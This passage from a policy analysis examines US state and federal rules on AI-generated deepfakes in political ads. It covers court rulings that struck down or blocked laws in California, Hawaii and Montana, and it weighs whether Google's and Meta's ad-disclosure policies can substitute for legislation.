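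Legislative records from California suggest that platforms influenced lawmakers mainly through weak enforcement, which became a reason to legislate. The Office of Assemblymember Berman (2024), who wrote AB 2655, complained in a press release that technology companies were cutting their trust and safety teams "and walking away from any responsibility".

Industry groups also tried to influence the bill directly. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, published *AB 2655, “Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024” (Oppose)* (2024), a letter in which it and four other organizations opposed the bill. The groups accepted that lawmakers' concerns about election disinformation were valid and offered to work on other solutions, but California passed the bill.

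### Why there is no federal rule

Congress has passed no law on AI in political ads. The FEC spent more than a year considering a rule and decided in 2024 not to write one. Sridhar explains that it confirmed its existing rules on fraudulent misrepresentation apply regardless of the technology used. Those rules mainly bar a federal candidate's campaign from pretending to speak for another candidate or party. A super PAC is not a candidate's campaign, so the rules would do little about the deepfakes of Senator Ossoff.

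The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed a rule in July 2024 that would have required radio and television stations and cable companies to tell audiences when a political ad contained AI-made material. The proposal has since stalled. It would not have covered ads on Google or Meta, so even if adopted, it would have left rules for online ads to the companies and the states.

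Members of Congress continue to propose rules. Gueorguieva and colleagues write that in October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown proposed requiring simulated or altered video or audio of candidates to carry either an "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol resembling the copyright sign.

Other federal efforts would limit state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. A draft bill from two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

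It is unclear whether these bills would affect election ads. The House draft would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A law requiring campaigns to label their ads regulates the use of AI rather than its development, so it would probably survive. The Senate draft could reach further, depending on its final wording.

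### What courts have done to the state laws

Private lawsuits have so far been the greatest threat to state laws on election deepfakes. The plaintiffs include satirists, a state legislator, a political committee and X.

| Law | Who must obey it | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Large online platforms | Struck down, August 2025 | Section 230 |
| California AB 2839 | Almost anyone who distributes the content | Struck down, August 2025 | First Amendment |
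| Hawaii Act 191 | Almost anyone who distributes the content | Struck down, January 2026 | First Amendment |
| Montana SB 25 | People running AI-made campaign ads | Blocked for one committee and its organizer, September 2026 | First Amendment concerns |
| Minnesota's 2023 ban | Anyone who distributes the content | Still in force | Challengers sued too late or lacked standing |

AB 2655 was the California law that required platforms to block or label deceptive election content. In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Section 230, a federal law, overrides it. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against online services, so the court did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. The decision doesn't bind judges in other states, but any state that orders platforms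 to police their users' deepfakes will face the same objection. Platforms' own labeling rules are therefore hard to replace with a state law, at least while Section 230 stands.

AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election content. The same judge temporarily blocked it on October 2, 2024, 15 days after it became law, and struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The lead plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody ad with an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice.

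The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. California met the first requirement because the court accepted that deepfakes threaten elections. It cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that seemed to come from Joe Biden and urged people not to vote.

The law failed the second part because the court thought California had less restrictive options:

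- people harmed by a deepfake can already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy;
- the state could ban only provable falsehoods, such as a wrong date or place for voting;
- it could let only candidates who were actually harmed sue;
- it could rely on fact-checking, including tools that private companies already offer.

For the last of these, the court cited expert evidence about Community Notes, which X's users write to correct misleading posts, and Grok, the chatbot built into X. It thus counted a private platform's voluntary features as a reason the state didn't need its law. Neither feature is an advertising rule, but a future plaintiff could make the same argument about Google's and Meta's declaration rules, which are much closer to what the states require.

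The Hawaii ruling is a greater threat to laws that only require a label. Act 191 allowed deceptive election media if it carried a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that requiring this disclaimer was itself a regulation of the speaker's content. The court quoted the line in *Kohls* that such a notice on satire "would kill the joke". It ruled on January 30, three days before the law's restrictions were due to apply again for the election year.

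Hawaii's expert argued that teaching voters to recognize deepfakes would cost more than a ban. The court replied that a state may not restrict speech merely because doing so is more efficient. This puts states in a difficult position, since labels appeal to lawmakers largely because they are cheap.

A disclosure law lighter than Hawaii's might survive a court challenge. Hawaii's law covered individuals' unpaid posts as well as paid ads, demanded a very prominent notice and carried criminal penalties. The Supreme Court has upheld requirements that political ads state who paid for them, and a short notice about AI is closer to those requirements than Hawaii's law was. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2355* (2024) describes such a law, which requires political committees to disclose AI in their own ads. The plaintiffs who defeated California's other two laws did not challenge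 this one. Of the three, it is the closest to Google's rule, and California passed it a year after Google announced that rule.

Montana law requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and the Accountability in State Government PAC planned to use AI in ads about legislative races. They feared prosecution because officials had already acted on complaints during the primary, as Lutey (2026) explains in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. In September, Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against them.

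The order did not change Google's and Meta's rules, so if the committee bought space from either company for an ad with a realistic fake of a legislative candidate, it still had to declare the fake. The state could no longer require a notice on the same ad on television.

Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes has survived without a ruling that it is constitutional. A federal appeals court left it in force because Mary Franson, a state legislator, waited 16 months after it passed to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). X argued that Section 230 overrides the ban, but a judge held that it lacked standing, the legal right to bring that claim, in a ruling FindLaw dates to December 2, 2025. The ruling did not address X's First Amendment argument (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*).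 X has since amended its case, and the state's attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X still hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

X's own terms of service seem to have counted against it. Goldman (2025), in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, quotes a court, apparently the one in Minnesota, reasoning that the terms make clear X does not endorse the intent of users who post deepfakes. Because Minnesota's law punishes only people who intend to harm a candidate or influence an election, those terms made the state less likely to prosecute X.

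The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented Kohls, republished a commentary titled *Almost Every First Generation State AI Law Has Failed* (2026) that treats results like these as a sweeping defeat. The title is too strong for election laws, because these rulings went against laws in three of the 31 states that have them. However, the reasoning in the California and Hawaii rulings would apply to many of the other states' laws, and none of these courts upheld a state's law on its merits.

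### Whether private rules can stand in for law

The case that platform rules fill a gap is strongest in the United States. In June 2026, 19 states had no law on election deepfakes, and candidates there had only the platforms' rules to rely on. Private companies can also require things that a state may not, because nobody can bring a First Amendment challenge against a company's policy. Google and Meta both make advertisers declare realistic satire, the kind of compelled label that courts in California and Hawaii rejected.

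Platform rules substitute for law only as far as the companies choose. A campaign that dislikes Google's rule can run the same deepfake on X, which requires no declaration, or on television, where a station generally can't refuse a candidate's own ad.

States passed laws faster after Google's announcement. Four did so in the four years before it, and 22 more did in the 22 months after. This is evidence against the argument that private rules delay state legislation by letting companies tell lawmakers they have already dealt with the problem. AI tools improved rapidly over the same period, so states might have acted even faster without the platforms' rules, but the delay can't have been large.

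The federal record is also weak evidence that private measures delayed the law. The FEC said it did not write a rule because existing law already applied to AI. The *Kohls* decision is better evidence that private measures can hold back the law, because they helped defeat a statute that had already passed.

The objection that companies can reverse their rules at will is better founded. Meta unilaterally narrowed its political rule to third-party generative AI and moved its commercial labels into a menu. But several of the statutes did not last longer than the platform rules. A judge blocked AB 2839 after it had been in force for 15 days, while Google has kept its declaration rule since November 2023.

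Laws and platform rules end differently. A judge who strikes down a law has to give reasons in public, and the state can appeal or pass a new version. California's legislature was already considering a narrower version of AB 2839 in July 2025, a month before the court struck down the original, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502* (2025). When Meta dropped ordinary editing from its rule, candidates who had relied on the old wording had no hearing, appeal or vote on a replacement.

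Sridhar, who works in industry self-regulation, presents private standards as a complement to law, not a substitute. The history of commercial labels supports that view, since Google built its visible notice for places where the law required one. For political ads, however, private rules could end up replacing law. If Congress overrode state AI laws, including those on elections, and passed nothing like Brown's disclaimer, Google's and Meta's policies would become the main rules on AI in American political ads. Either company could then drop its rule without breaking any law.
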